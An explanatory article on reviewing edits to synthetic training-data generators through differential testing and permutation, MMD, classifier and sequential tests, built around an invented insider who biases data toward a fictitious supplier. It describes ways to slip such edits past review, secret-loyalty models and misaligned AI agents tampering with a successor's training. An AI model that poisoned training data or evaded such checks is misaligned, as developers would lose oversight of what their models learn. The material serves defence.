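# Differential testing of synthetic-data generators before approving a change

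## What a generator edit is and why it needs its own review

Synthetic data is training material that a model writes in place of a person. Developers of large language models use it for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They also use it for the question-answer pairs that teach a model to behave as an assistant, and for the rankings of answers used in reinforcement learning. A generator is everything that turns seed inputs into synthetic training records: prompts, models, sampling settings, code, filters and any judge, which is a language model that scores or ranks responses to produce a training signal. A generator edit is a proposed change to any of these parts.

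A generator edit is often tiny, but it can alter millions of records that nobody will read. One way to review it is differential testing, in which the reviewer runs the approved generator and the edited one on the same inputs and examines where their outputs differ. Engineers have tested compilers this way since the 1990s. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the full procedure on a data generator, so the case for it rests on evidence about its components and about similar tasks.

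### From seed input to training record

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a generator from start to finish. Its seed inputs are about 21.5 million queries, mostly typed by people into chatbots, search engines and forums. A first filter removes harmful queries and any that overlap with standard benchmarks. A small language model then turns each remaining query into a template by replacing its specifics with labelled blanks, which yields about 18 million templates. Software matches the templates to documents from a large text collection and keeps matches with a similarity score above 0.865, a threshold the team picked by hand. A second small model fills in the blanks from the document and composes an answer, mostly by copying passages from the document. The judge then grades every pair on a rubric (its written criteria) from 1, for irrelevant answers, to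 5, for answers that address the query with nothing extraneous, vague or repetitive. Only pairs that score 4 or more stay. Finally, code labels the two halves of each pair "Instruction" and "Answer" to make a training record. The public dataset holds more than a billion of these records.

An edit can change any of these steps. Dropping one source of queries changes what the model is trained on. Lowering the pass mark from 4 to 3 lets in weaker answers. An edit can also have indirect effects. A 70-billion-parameter model, following written prompts, produced the roughly 50,000 examples used to train the template-writing model. A new sentence in those prompts could therefore affect all 18 million templates, even though the template-writing model never received that sentence as input.

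Filters and judges can change a dataset just by removing records. For example, if someone amends the rubric so that naming alternatives counts as extraneous, answers that compare options start to fail. The writing prompt is unchanged, and the old version could also have produced any record that survives.

*CuratorKIT* (2026) presents a toolkit for making post-training data, and one of its examples sets up an entire generator in about a dozen lines. One line names the source document, another the model that writes the questions and answers, and another the model that judges them. Two more set pass marks of 0.7. The judge is a separate model to avoid self-leniency, according to a comment beside its line. Replacing that judge or slightly changing a pass mark takes an edit of a few characters.

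Production pipelines have more parts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, lists separate data pipelines for mathematics, code, tool use, safety and other subjects. The new model learns from the answers of several outside models, called teachers, and the supervised stage uses more than 18 million samples. NVIDIA's internal audits found that some teachers occasionally wrote reasoning and answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. The team then removed records that matched patterns such as "our values". Choosing those teachers was enough to introduce the slant, even if nobody intended it. The filter is a short list of patterns that can also be edited, and it would miss a record that favoured one company in neutral language. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a larger model in the same family, lists among its released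 files the reward model that NVIDIA used as a judge in reinforcement learning. Such a judge shapes the trained model through its verdicts, so a human reviewer has even less to read.

### Why reviewers approve the generator and not the records

Generators produce too many records for a person to read. At thirty seconds a record, one person would need about 150,000 hours, or some 75 working years, to read the 18 million samples behind *Nemotron 3 Nano*, and more than 4,000 working years to read the billion pairs of *FineInstructions*. An approved edit, even of one line, also changes every later batch until somebody reverses it, because the same configuration runs again on new inputs. Reading would not be enough even if there were time for it, because some traits can pass through data that looks innocuous record by record, and a bias is usually a matter of how often something happens, which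 no single record can show.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much changing only the generator's prompt affects a model trained on its output. They had a 1-billion-parameter model rephrase web text under different prompts. They then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on each result, mixed half and half with original web text, and scored it on 12 benchmarks. The average score was 11.81 out of 100 with a prompt that asked for extracted knowledge, and 15.31 with one that asked for a mathematical word problem and a worked solution. Using a 27-billion-parameter model to rephrase the text under the same mathematical prompt changed the score much less, from 15.31 to 14.76.

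These prompts ask for quite different documents, so the spread is weak evidence about what adding one sentence to a prompt would do. The benchmarks also measure ability, which an insider may not care about. Still, judging by these numbers, a team that reviews its choice of model closely but only glances at prompt edits before approving them has its priorities backwards.

### The insider threat

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they note that the definition applies equally well to an AI system. They say insiders are dangerous because they have legitimate access, understand the organisation's security and may have authority over colleagues. For a generator, an insider could be an engineer who maintains the prompts, a contractor who looks after the rubric, or a manager who can approve an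 edit with little scrutiny.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, offer the most developed threat model for this setting. They separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. An outsider can attempt either by planting text on the public web and hoping it passes the developer's filters. Post-training data, however, comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access, which also lets them study the filters and craft data to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than pretraining data, but they give no measurements. They also describe attacks on the filters themselves, in which someone replaces a good filter with a worse one or tampers with its development. An insider who can edit a generator doesn't need to write any poisoned records,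 because the generator will produce them.

Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers because they have strong motives, large resources and a record of similar operations against other critical technologies. They rate insiders as moderately likely, and note that the two groups overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. They worry about executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need, and about junior researchers and engineers, who handle the training pipelines directly and attract less notice. They also list misaligned AI agents that tamper with the training of a successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, so the author of a generator edit may well be an AI agent.

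People who study this threat worry most about secret loyalty, a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. Banerjee and Aarne focus on its most sophisticated form, a model that schemes for its patron in any situation without needing a trigger. They judged that models still lacked the awareness and agency for this but might gain them soon. They consider plain ideological bias the least worrying form of subversion because evaluators can expose it by prompting the model repeatedly on politically sensitive topics.

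That reassurance depends on knowing which topics to test. A bias towards one supplier in one type of request can be as consistent as a political slant, and it is much harder to find by chance because nobody has a list of every firm, person or product an insider might want to favour.

Banerjee and Aarne propose several defences, including multi-party authorisation, where no one can change a filter alone. A second approver helps only if they can see what the edit does.

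### An edit that got past review

A case involving a chatbot, not a data generator, shows the organisational half of the problem. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone made the change without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

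xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. The company said that the change had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised further checks on employees' edits. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation, an unauthorised modification, for an incident in February. All of this is the company's own account, and Engadget pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the personnel involved.

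People noticed the edit because it was clumsy and made a chatbot change the subject in public. If someone had made a similar edit to a generator, the odd answers would have gone into a training file instead. A more careful author would also have kept the answers on topic, making the edit harder to notice.

### What a text diff leaves out

Code reviewers normally work from a text diff, which shows the lines an edit adds and removes. For ordinary code, a skilled reader can often work out from those lines what the program will do, but this kind of review still misses bugs. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that an automated reviewer reading every code change would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The effect of a prompt edit is harder to predict from a diff, because it depends on how a particular model responds to the new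 wording across a million inputs.

In an invented example, a generator writes 1,000,000 question-answer pairs, and an engineer proposes adding two sentences to its prompt: "Keep answers under 80 words. When the user has to choose, name one option and give one reason." The declared change, the effect the author says the edit will have, is shorter answers, and the answers do become shorter. The edit also has a side change, an effect the author did not declare. On requests to choose a supplier, the share of answers that recommend a fictitious company called Northvale rises from 20% to 30%.

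Such requests make up 0.5% of inputs, or 5,000 of the million. The old version recommends Northvale in about 1,000 of them and the new version in about 1,500. The net change is therefore about 500 records, or 0.05% of the dataset.

The added sentences don't mention Northvale. The side change could be an accident. If the underlying model is slightly biased toward Northvale, answers that used to compare several suppliers now name only that one. The change could also be deliberate, since an insider might write fifty harmless-looking requests for brevity, test each one privately, and submit the one that shifted the answers most toward Northvale. The text diff and the stated reason for the edit would be the same in both cases.

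Reading a few outputs does not help much either. A reviewer who opens 200 random records will find, on average, one request to choose a supplier. An answer that recommends Northvale would not stand out, because the old version also recommended it one time in five.

Five hundred records in a million are not harmless just because they are few. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That result does not carry over directly, because those documents were meant to teach the model a trigger, whereas the Northvale records are ordinary answers with a shifted frequency. Only testing can show how strongly a trained model would pick up that shift.

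### Differential testing and its two error rates

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described the method from experience with C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A machine can write millions of test programs, but judging the results takes a lot of work because somebody has to know the right answer to each. Testers call a source of right answers an oracle. McKeeman instead fed the same program to several compilers. If one of them gave a different result, the tester had a possible bug, and if all of them agreed, the tester discarded the case. This approach uses computer time to save human effort. It found a compiler that rejected the legitimate expression 1==1==1 and another that crashed on the number 1E1000. McKeeman also warned of false positives. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two different results can both be correct.

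He compared separate programs that ought to agree. Engineers at Google apply the same idea to successive versions of one program, running both on the same input, as Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*. This form suits a generator edit. There is no oracle for which supplier to recommend, but the old version can serve as a reference point because somebody has already approved it, whether or not its answers were ideal.

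McKeeman, however, relied on differences being rare in usable software, so that each one was worth a look. That condition fails here because a generator usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same version will phrase most answers differently. A single difference therefore means very little. The reviewer has to compare rates, and rates fluctuate by chance.

This is where two statistical terms come in. The false-alarm rate of a test is the probability that it reports a difference when there is none. Its power is the probability that it reports a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Suppose a reviewer takes 100 requests to choose a supplier, runs both versions on them, and blocks the edit if the new version recommends Northvale at least 6 times more than the old one does. If the edit is harmless and both versions really recommend Northvale 20% of the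 time, chance alone will produce a gap that large in about one review out of six, so the false-alarm rate is about 17%. If the true rate has risen to 30%, the rule blocks the edit about 77% of the time, and that is its power. Against a smaller rise, to 25%, the same rule has a power of just under one half. (All these figures treat the answers as independent draws.)

The reviewer can instead require a gap of at least 12. This reduces false alarms to about 2%, but power against the rise to 30% falls to about 40%, so the test misses the edit more often than not. Reducing false alarms without missing more edits requires a larger sample of answers.

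False alarms waste hours, and they can also lead developers to ignore the review. McKeeman recalled developers who dismissed machine-found bugs with "Nobody would do that", and he concluded that the testing is pointless if developers cannot or will not use its results. They would probably also dismiss a review that stopped one harmless edit in six.

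## Running the old and new versions on the same inputs

A reviewer can make that false-alarm rate much lower without collecting more answers by running the two versions carefully. The reviewer freezes both versions, has someone other than the edit's author draw the inputs, runs both versions on them, keeps every intermediate output, and then runs the old version a second time.

### The five steps

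Freezing a version means fixing all of its parts, including the sampling settings, which should stay as they are in production. Lowering the temperature reduces how much chance enters the choice of each word, so two runs agree more often, but it also changes the model's behaviour. For that reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. In a generator, a lower temperature could hide the shift the reviewer is looking for. Suppose that on some request the old version names Northvale in 20% of its answers and the new version in 30%, and both usually name a rival. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely word, both would probably name the rival every time.

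The inputs should be drawn after the edit is frozen, because an author who knows them can rewrite the edit until it looks harmless on them. The draw should also be unpredictable. Among the Google engineers who told Gulzar and colleagues that they sampled their test inputs, 72% used simple methods such as random sampling or taking the first 1% of the data. The first 1% may be enough to catch accidental problems, but an insider would know in advance which records it contains.

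Both versions should then run at the same time on the same machines. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the share of well-behaved answers an unmodified model gave to a fixed set of questions varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. About 21% of participants in the Google survey save the old version's outputs and reuse them, which avoids running the same program twice on the same data. With a generator, reusing saved outputs could make the effect of a server change look like an effect of the edit.

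Keeping intermediate outputs lets the reviewer find the step where the versions first differ. For a pipeline like *FineInstructions*, that means saving each query, its template, the matched document, the draft answer, the judge's score and the decision to keep or drop the pair. With only the final records, the reviewer couldn't tell which step caused a rise in Northvale recommendations.

The second run of the old version uses the same inputs but a different random seed. Reusing the seed might reproduce the first run exactly and hide the generator's random variation.

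### Why the same-version run sets the yardstick

Software engineers developed this method for web services. *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that X (then Twitter) built to send each request to the new code, the old code and a second copy of the old code. The two old copies can disagree because of timestamps, random choices or data that changes between calls. Diffy counts how often they disagree over all requests, and if the new code disagrees with the old about equally often, it treats the differences as noise.

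The closest published match for language models is *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which tests whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. The unmodified model answered 220 prompts twice, and a judge rated every answer from 1 to 7. Because both sets of answers came from the same model, the true average difference between their ratings was zero, even if the judge was biased. The measured average difference was 0.05 points, well within chance, but the differences on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.94 points.

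Forty of the prompts were hard mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Across two runs of the unmodified model, the outcome, right or wrong, was the same on only 31 of them. A compressed copy of the model matched the outcomes of the first run on 35. Without the second run, a reader could easily have blamed compression for the five mismatches, even though the original model's two runs differed on nine problems. Kaplan argues that the same design suits testing a changed system prompt, though the experiments cover only methods of running a model more cheaply.

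The same-version run also checks whether the test raises too many false alarms. In the study of model behaviour, Kaplan compared two samples from each of 40 model configurations on questions about self-interest. The samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as a 5% false-alarm rate predicts. But one engineer told Gulzar and colleagues that a team had put the same program on both sides of its test and got "a significant regression". A test that raises such alarms can't support any verdict on an edit until someone fixes it.

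A single repeat gives only one overall difference, which might be small or large by chance, so the reviewer should estimate the noise from the differences on the hundreds or thousands of individual inputs. If the budget allows, a second run of the new version is also useful because it shows whether the edit has made the outputs more variable.

Diffy's rule can miss a large change in how often the generator recommends a particular option. Suppose the old version recommends Northvale in half its answers to a certain kind of request. Two runs of the old version will then disagree on half of those requests. If the new version recommends Northvale every time, it will also disagree with the old version on half of them. Because the two disagreement rates are equal, a reviewer following the rule would dismiss the rise from 50% to 100% as noise. The reviewer also has to compare how often each version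 recommends Northvale.

### How Google handles noisy differences

Gulzar and colleagues surveyed 117 engineers about differential testing, interviewed five, and analysed logs from more than 280,000 runs of 2,104 tests. Teams run the trusted "base" version and the modified "test" version on the same inputs, which they take from production or generate, and a program compares the intermediate and final outputs. Over two-thirds of participants used between 1,000 and a million input records, and 58% rated the method's usefulness at 8 or more out of 10. Participants liked that it catches effects on features the engineer making a change had never thought about, which is also the reason to use it on a generator.

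Sixty-six participants said the tests took too long, and around 50 reported flaky results, meaning results that change from run to run even though the code has not changed. A change that alters every output, such as an edit that shortens every answer, also causes trouble, because a single difference caused by a bug is hard to find among thousands of intended ones.

Teams deal with noise partly by telling the comparison program what to ignore. Web page tests, for example, strip out the styling code and compare only the content. Some teams keep lists of differences to ignore, and one engineer complained that no shared tool makes those entries expire. In generator tests, a forgotten entry would help an insider conceal a change. A rule that ignores changes in company names, added years ago to reduce noise in a test, would hide the Northvale shift completely.

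Another remedy is to repeat the test. Mihali, Elver and Vyukov describe a tool that runs random programs on different versions of the Linux kernel, reruns any program whose results differ, and reports it only if the mismatch appears in every rerun. That works for a kernel, which should do the same thing each time. But a rise from 20% to 30% in Northvale recommendations would almost never appear in every rerun of a given request, so the tool would not report it.

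People can also sort the differences by hand. *Using Large Language Models to Support the Workflow of Differential Testing* (2025), a study of a team at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, describes the laborious work of labelling each difference as a regression, an expected change or an incidental one caused by chance or timing. Regressions correspond roughly to side changes in a generator edit, and expected changes to declared ones. The incidental label doesn't carry over to generators, because a reviewer can't tell from one answer whether the edit or chance caused the difference.

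Google's use of real inputs, a trusted base version and saved intermediate outputs therefore also works for a random generator, but its practice of judging each difference on its own does not.

### Why pairing on inputs helps

Suppose that one request in four concerns packaging, and that the old version recommends Northvale in 80% of its answers to those requests and never otherwise, for an overall rate of 20%. Suppose also that the edit is harmless, and that the reviewer tests each version on its own random sample of 100 requests. One sample might contain 20 packaging requests and the other 30. That difference alone is enough to produce a gap of about 8 Northvale recommendations.

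If both versions get the same 100 requests, the comparison no longer includes error from variation between two sets of requests. The standard error of the difference, its typical size when nothing has changed, falls from 5.7 percentage points to 2.8. The rule from the previous section, which blocks an edit at a gap of 6 points or more, would raise a false alarm in about 3% of reviews, down from 17%.

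Pairing helps more when the inputs differ more and the two versions agree more about them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Pairing removes the part of this variance that the two versions share. In an example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, two models get about half of the 164 problems on a programming test right. Their scores must differ by 11 points to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance if they are treated as unrelated samples, but only by 8 points if they are paired.

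### More inputs or more outputs per input

A reviewer with a fixed budget can run many inputs once or fewer inputs several times. Suppose there are *m* inputs and each version writes *k* outputs for each one. Each input then yields one number, the new version's average minus the old version's. That number varies between inputs because the edit affects some inputs more than others, and because each average still contains some chance. If τ² is the variance of the true effect across inputs and σ² is the variance of outputs for the same input, averaged over both versions, then:

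variance of the estimated average difference = (τ² + 2σ²/*k*) / *m*

Miller gives this formula for the case where both versions write the same number of outputs. Adding outputs reduces only the second term, while adding inputs reduces both terms.

To put numbers on it, suppose a harmful edit leaves the packaging requests alone but affects another fifth of requests, on which the old version never named Northvale. The new version names it in half its answers there, so the overall rate rises from 20% to 30%. The true effect is 50 points on a fifth of inputs and zero on the rest, which gives τ² = 0.04. The within-input variance σ² is 0.065. With 1,000 outputs from each version, the reviewer has these choices:

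| Inputs | Outputs per input | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.4 points |

With ten inputs, the error is nearly two-thirds of the 10-point effect, and about one sample in nine would contain no affected requests. Generating more outputs from the same inputs cannot fix this. Even with unlimited outputs per input, 100 inputs leave an error of 2.0 points, which is larger than the error from 1,000 inputs with one output each.

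Miller gives a similar example comparing two models on a 198-question test. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, collecting the same number of answers by asking 1,980 questions once each would cut it to about 4.2.

If an edit affects every input equally, τ² is zero and only the total number of outputs matters. For a fixed number of outputs, using more inputs is therefore never worse, provided the extra inputs are free. They nearly are for most generators, which have millions of seed inputs, but not for rare slices or handwritten probes. Wang found that once models are paired, randomness in their answers usually outweighs the differences between questions. In the programming example, averaging many answers per question lowers the 8-point threshold to between 2 and 4 points.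 *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that, on coding problems, repeats become worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one answer. That figure is for scores rather than paired differences, and pairing would probably lower it.

The *m* in the formula also has to be the number of independent inputs. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. A thousand inputs built from the same few templates or documents may carry little more information than a few dozen unrelated ones.

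### Before the filters, after them and in the final dataset

The reviewer should compare the two versions' raw outputs, the records that pass filtering, and the finished datasets, because an edit can cause problems that only appear at a later stage.

For the 5,000 supplier requests in the million-record batch, the old version recommends Northvale in 1,000 answers and other suppliers in 4,000. Its filter keeps 60% of each group, so Northvale accounts for 600 of the 3,000 surviving records, or 20%. The edit changes only the filter, which now also rejects answers that mention alternatives. If the Northvale answers tend to name one firm and the others tend to compare several, the new filter might keep all 600 Northvale records but only 1,400 of the others, raising Northvale's share to 30%.

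The raw outputs match because nobody changed the prompt or the model. But after filtering, Northvale's share has risen from 20% to 30%, even though the number of Northvale records is the same. If the pipeline keeps generating until it has 3,000 supplier records, the finished dataset will contain about 900 that recommend Northvale, 300 more than before. Counting Northvale records right after the filter would not have revealed this increase.

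Saved raw outputs make an edit like this much easier to examine, because the reviewer can pass the same answers through both filters and so remove the randomness of generation. Every difference then comes from the edit if the filter is ordinary code, while a judge leaves some noise, though probably much less than if the answers were regenerated. In the tests of cheaper ways to run a model, Kaplan had the judge rate some of the answers twice, and it gave the same score 86% of the time. The judge's inconsistency accounted for 8% to 12% of the variance in the paired comparisons.

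Filtering can also break the pairing, because one version may keep its record for an input while the other drops it. The reviewer should count "dropped" as an outcome and look at which inputs had their records dropped, rather than compare only the inputs whose records both versions keep. In the Northvale case, the answers that pass both filters are identical, so comparing only those would show no difference.

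Gulzar and colleagues describe some Google teams that build new machine-learning training data every week from the previous 60 days of raw data. They compare each finished dataset with the old one and release it only if the differences fall within preset thresholds. A fixed threshold catches sudden changes, but an insider could stay below it every week and still change the data substantially over a year. Comparing each dataset with an older approved one as well as with last week's would make that harder.

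### Edits that change the inputs

Some edits change the set of inputs, for example by adding or dropping a source of queries or changing the rule that removes duplicates. The reviewer can still pair the inputs that both versions share, but those pairs will not show the effect of the new mix. Suppose an edit adds queries from a trade forum, and packaging requests rise from a quarter of supplier requests to three-eighths. The generator treats every request as it did before, so the paired difference is zero, yet Northvale's overall share rises from 20% to 30%.

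The reviewer therefore has to divide the inputs into those that both versions use, those that the edit removes and those that it adds. Inputs in the last two groups can't be paired, so they must be compared as separate random samples, which gives a larger error than pairing would. In the packaging example, separate samples would need four times as many inputs to match the precision of paired ones.

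The reviewer can often pair outputs on an earlier input that the edit didn't change. If an edit changes how a pipeline like *FineInstructions* turns queries into templates, the templates will differ between versions, but the reviewer can still pair on the original queries, which stay the same.

An edit that changes both the inputs and the prompt needs more runs. Running the old prompt on the new inputs shows the effect of the inputs alone, and running the new prompt on the old inputs does the same for the prompt. It is usually simpler to ask the edit's author to submit the two changes separately.

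## Testing whether two sets of outputs differ

Running both versions gives the reviewer two large sets of texts. The examples so far compared them by counting recommendations of Northvale, but a reviewer who doesn't already suspect Northvale has no reason to count those. Several statistical tests can instead compare the two sets as a whole and show whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Most of them use a permutation test to judge this.

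### Shuffling the version labels

If an edit changes nothing, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and swapping them makes no difference. A permutation test uses this fact as follows:

1. Run each version *k* times on every input and label each output old or new.
2. Compute a statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the two groups are.
3. For each input, pool its 2*k* outputs and deal them at random into a new "old" group and a new "new" group of *k* each.
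4. Compute the statistic again with the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 999.
6. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the labels are unrelated to the outputs. If 12 of the 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.3%. Adding one counts the real labelling among the possible ones, so the p-value can never be zero. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the same formula. A reviewer who blocks an edit only when the p-value is 5% or less has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

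With one output per version, shuffling an input means tossing a coin to decide whether to swap its two labels. Suppose that on 100 supplier requests, only the new version names Northvale on 14, only the old version names it on 4, and the two agree on the other 82. Swapping labels on those 82 doesn't change the difference between the versions' counts, so the result depends only on the other 18. The p-value for a rise of 10 recommendations is therefore the chance of getting 14 or more heads in 18 fair coin tosses, which is about 1.5%.

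Shuffling within each input preserves the benefit of pairing. Pooling all 200 answers from the packaging example before shuffling would give the two groups different numbers of packaging requests. The differences between shuffled groups would then typically be about twice as large, and a real gap of 8 points would look like chance variation.

Records built from the same template are not independent, so the reviewer has to swap their version labels together. If each version writes one template and fills it a hundred times, the reviewer should swap the labels of those hundred records as a block.

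### Comparing average embeddings

The permutation test works with any statistic, and the choice of statistic determines which changes it can find. A simple choice is the distance between the average embedding of one version's outputs and the average embedding of the other's. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

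*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) used this statistic to look for ideological edits to a chatbot's system prompt. It borrowed the test from Levin and colleagues, who designed it to detect whether a service was using someone else's proprietary prompt. For each experiment, GPT-4o wrote five open-ended questions. The chatbot answered each question several times under a neutral system prompt and several times under a second prompt, which in most cases added a bias. Some biased prompts only gave the model a religious identity. Others gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it to let its values guide its answers without mentioning them, and the questions in those experiments covered politics in general.

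Across three models, the test detected the religious prompts in 222 of 231 comparisons and the conspiracy prompts in 185 of 186. It also detected a version of Grok 4's published system prompt with an added conservative Christian worldview in all 37 comparisons, though these all used the same edit. Across the experiments, it raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had not changed. These are good results for a test that takes few resources, but they may not carry over to subtler changes, because a new identity probably affects most of a model's answers on politics or religion, while a shift in one supplier's share affects very few answers.

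An average can also stay the same while the outputs change. If the old version writes half its answers very formally and half very casually, and the new version writes them all in between, the two average embeddings may be the same.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect such changes because it compares outputs in pairs:

MMD² = E k(x,x′) + E k(y,y′) − 2E k(x,y)

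In this formula, x and x′ are two independent outputs from the old version, y and y′ are two from the new version, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two outputs are. The first term is the average similarity between two old outputs, the second is the average between two new outputs, and the third is the average between an old output and a new one, counted twice to balance the other two. If both versions produce each output equally often, the three averages are equal and the total is zero. Otherwise, the total is positive for any kernel that can detect the difference.

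Suppose every supplier answer names either Northvale or a fictitious rival, Eastmere, and the kernel is 1 if two answers name the same firm and 0 otherwise. The old version names Northvale 20% of the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The new version names it 30% of the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. An old answer and a new one match with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.02.

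*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to check whether companies that sell access to a model are really running that model. It compared only outputs written for the same prompt and averaged over prompts. Its best kernel counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token, or word piece. A stricter kernel, which counts only outputs that match completely, can in principle detect any difference, but a small sample of long texts may contain no identical outputs.

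They first tried the method on changes they had made themselves. They compared a model at full numerical precision with versions that were either compressed to lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, or watermarked with a statistical pattern that identifies generated text. Each test used 25 short Wikipedia extracts, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 outputs per extract, or 250 from each version, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

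Results varied widely around that median. The test detected one form of compression every time in Llama-3 70B but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further with a single pass through 1,000 computer-code examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though it used Wikipedia text. Swapping or retraining a model inside a generator may therefore also change outputs far from those the edit targeted.

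In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints, which were Llama models that nine companies offered over the internet. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The simulations are better evidence of the test's power, because outsiders can't verify what each company was running. The size of the discrepancy also only moderately predicted its importance. On programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two versions.

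### Training a classifier to tell the versions apart

MMD requires the reviewer to choose in advance what counts as similar, whereas a classifier can learn this from the data. The reviewer trains a classifier on outputs from some of the inputs, labelled by version, and then uses it to predict which version produced each output from the remaining inputs. If the two versions' outputs don't differ, the classifier will be right about half the time. An accuracy reliably above 50% means they differ, and shuffling the labels within each held-out input shows how far above 50% the accuracy could rise by chance.

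The split has to be by input, with all answers to the same request in the same half. Otherwise, the classifier can memorise details of particular requests and waste its capacity on them.

In the Northvale example, the best rule that uses only the supplier's name is to guess "new" for Northvale and "old" for Eastmere. It is right on 30% of new answers and 80% of old ones, for an accuracy of 55%. Detecting the difference with this rule, at 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, would take about 620 held-out answers, in addition to the data needed to find the rule.

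A classifier also finds the easiest difference first. The edit in the Northvale example is meant to keep answers under 80 words, so a classifier could probably reach very high accuracy from length alone. That accuracy would confirm the declared change but provide no information about suppliers.

### Testing while the answers come in

All these tests assume the sample size is fixed beforehand. A reviewer who repeats the test after every hundred answers, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, will have a false-alarm rate far above 5%, because each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. Sequential tests account for this repeated testing.

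*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on betting. Two versions of a model answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on how the two scores will differ, using a small neural network that learns from earlier answers. If the versions behave the same, no strategy can make the bettor's wealth grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A test that reports a difference when wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps its false-alarm rate within that limit, however often the reviewer checks the results.

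For Northvale, the score could be 1 if an answer recommends the firm and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bettor's wealth rises by 20% whenever only the new version names Northvale and falls by 20% whenever only the old version does. After the 100 requests above, with 14 gains and 4 losses, the wealth is about 5.3. The fixed test, with a p-value of 1.5%, would already have blocked the edit, but the sequential test continues. Another hundred requests with the same results would raise the wealth to about 28 and end the test. The sequential test takes longer here because it allows stopping at any time, although better-chosen stakes would shorten the delay.

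The test also has a tolerance, ε, for differences too small to matter. After each pair of answers, it divides the bettor's wealth by exp(ε), so the wealth grows only if the bet multiplied it by more than exp(ε). With ε at 0.01, the 5.3 in the example would be 1.9.

Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring a change they considered acceptable. In one experiment, they used the distance of 0.0038 between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. They had also trained five copies of the model further on unrelated tasks, which made the copies' answers more toxic. At such low tolerances, the test detected all five. In another experiment, they set the tolerance to the distance produced by adding worked examples to a translation prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model after only 100 samples in nearly every run.

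With the tolerance set to zero, Richter and colleagues tested models whose safety training they had partly undone. The test detected even the least altered models almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, with a false-alarm rate below 5%, so it is useful for rejecting a bad edit early. However, an insider who knows the tolerance can try to keep a harmful change below it. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors.

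### What the representation leaves out

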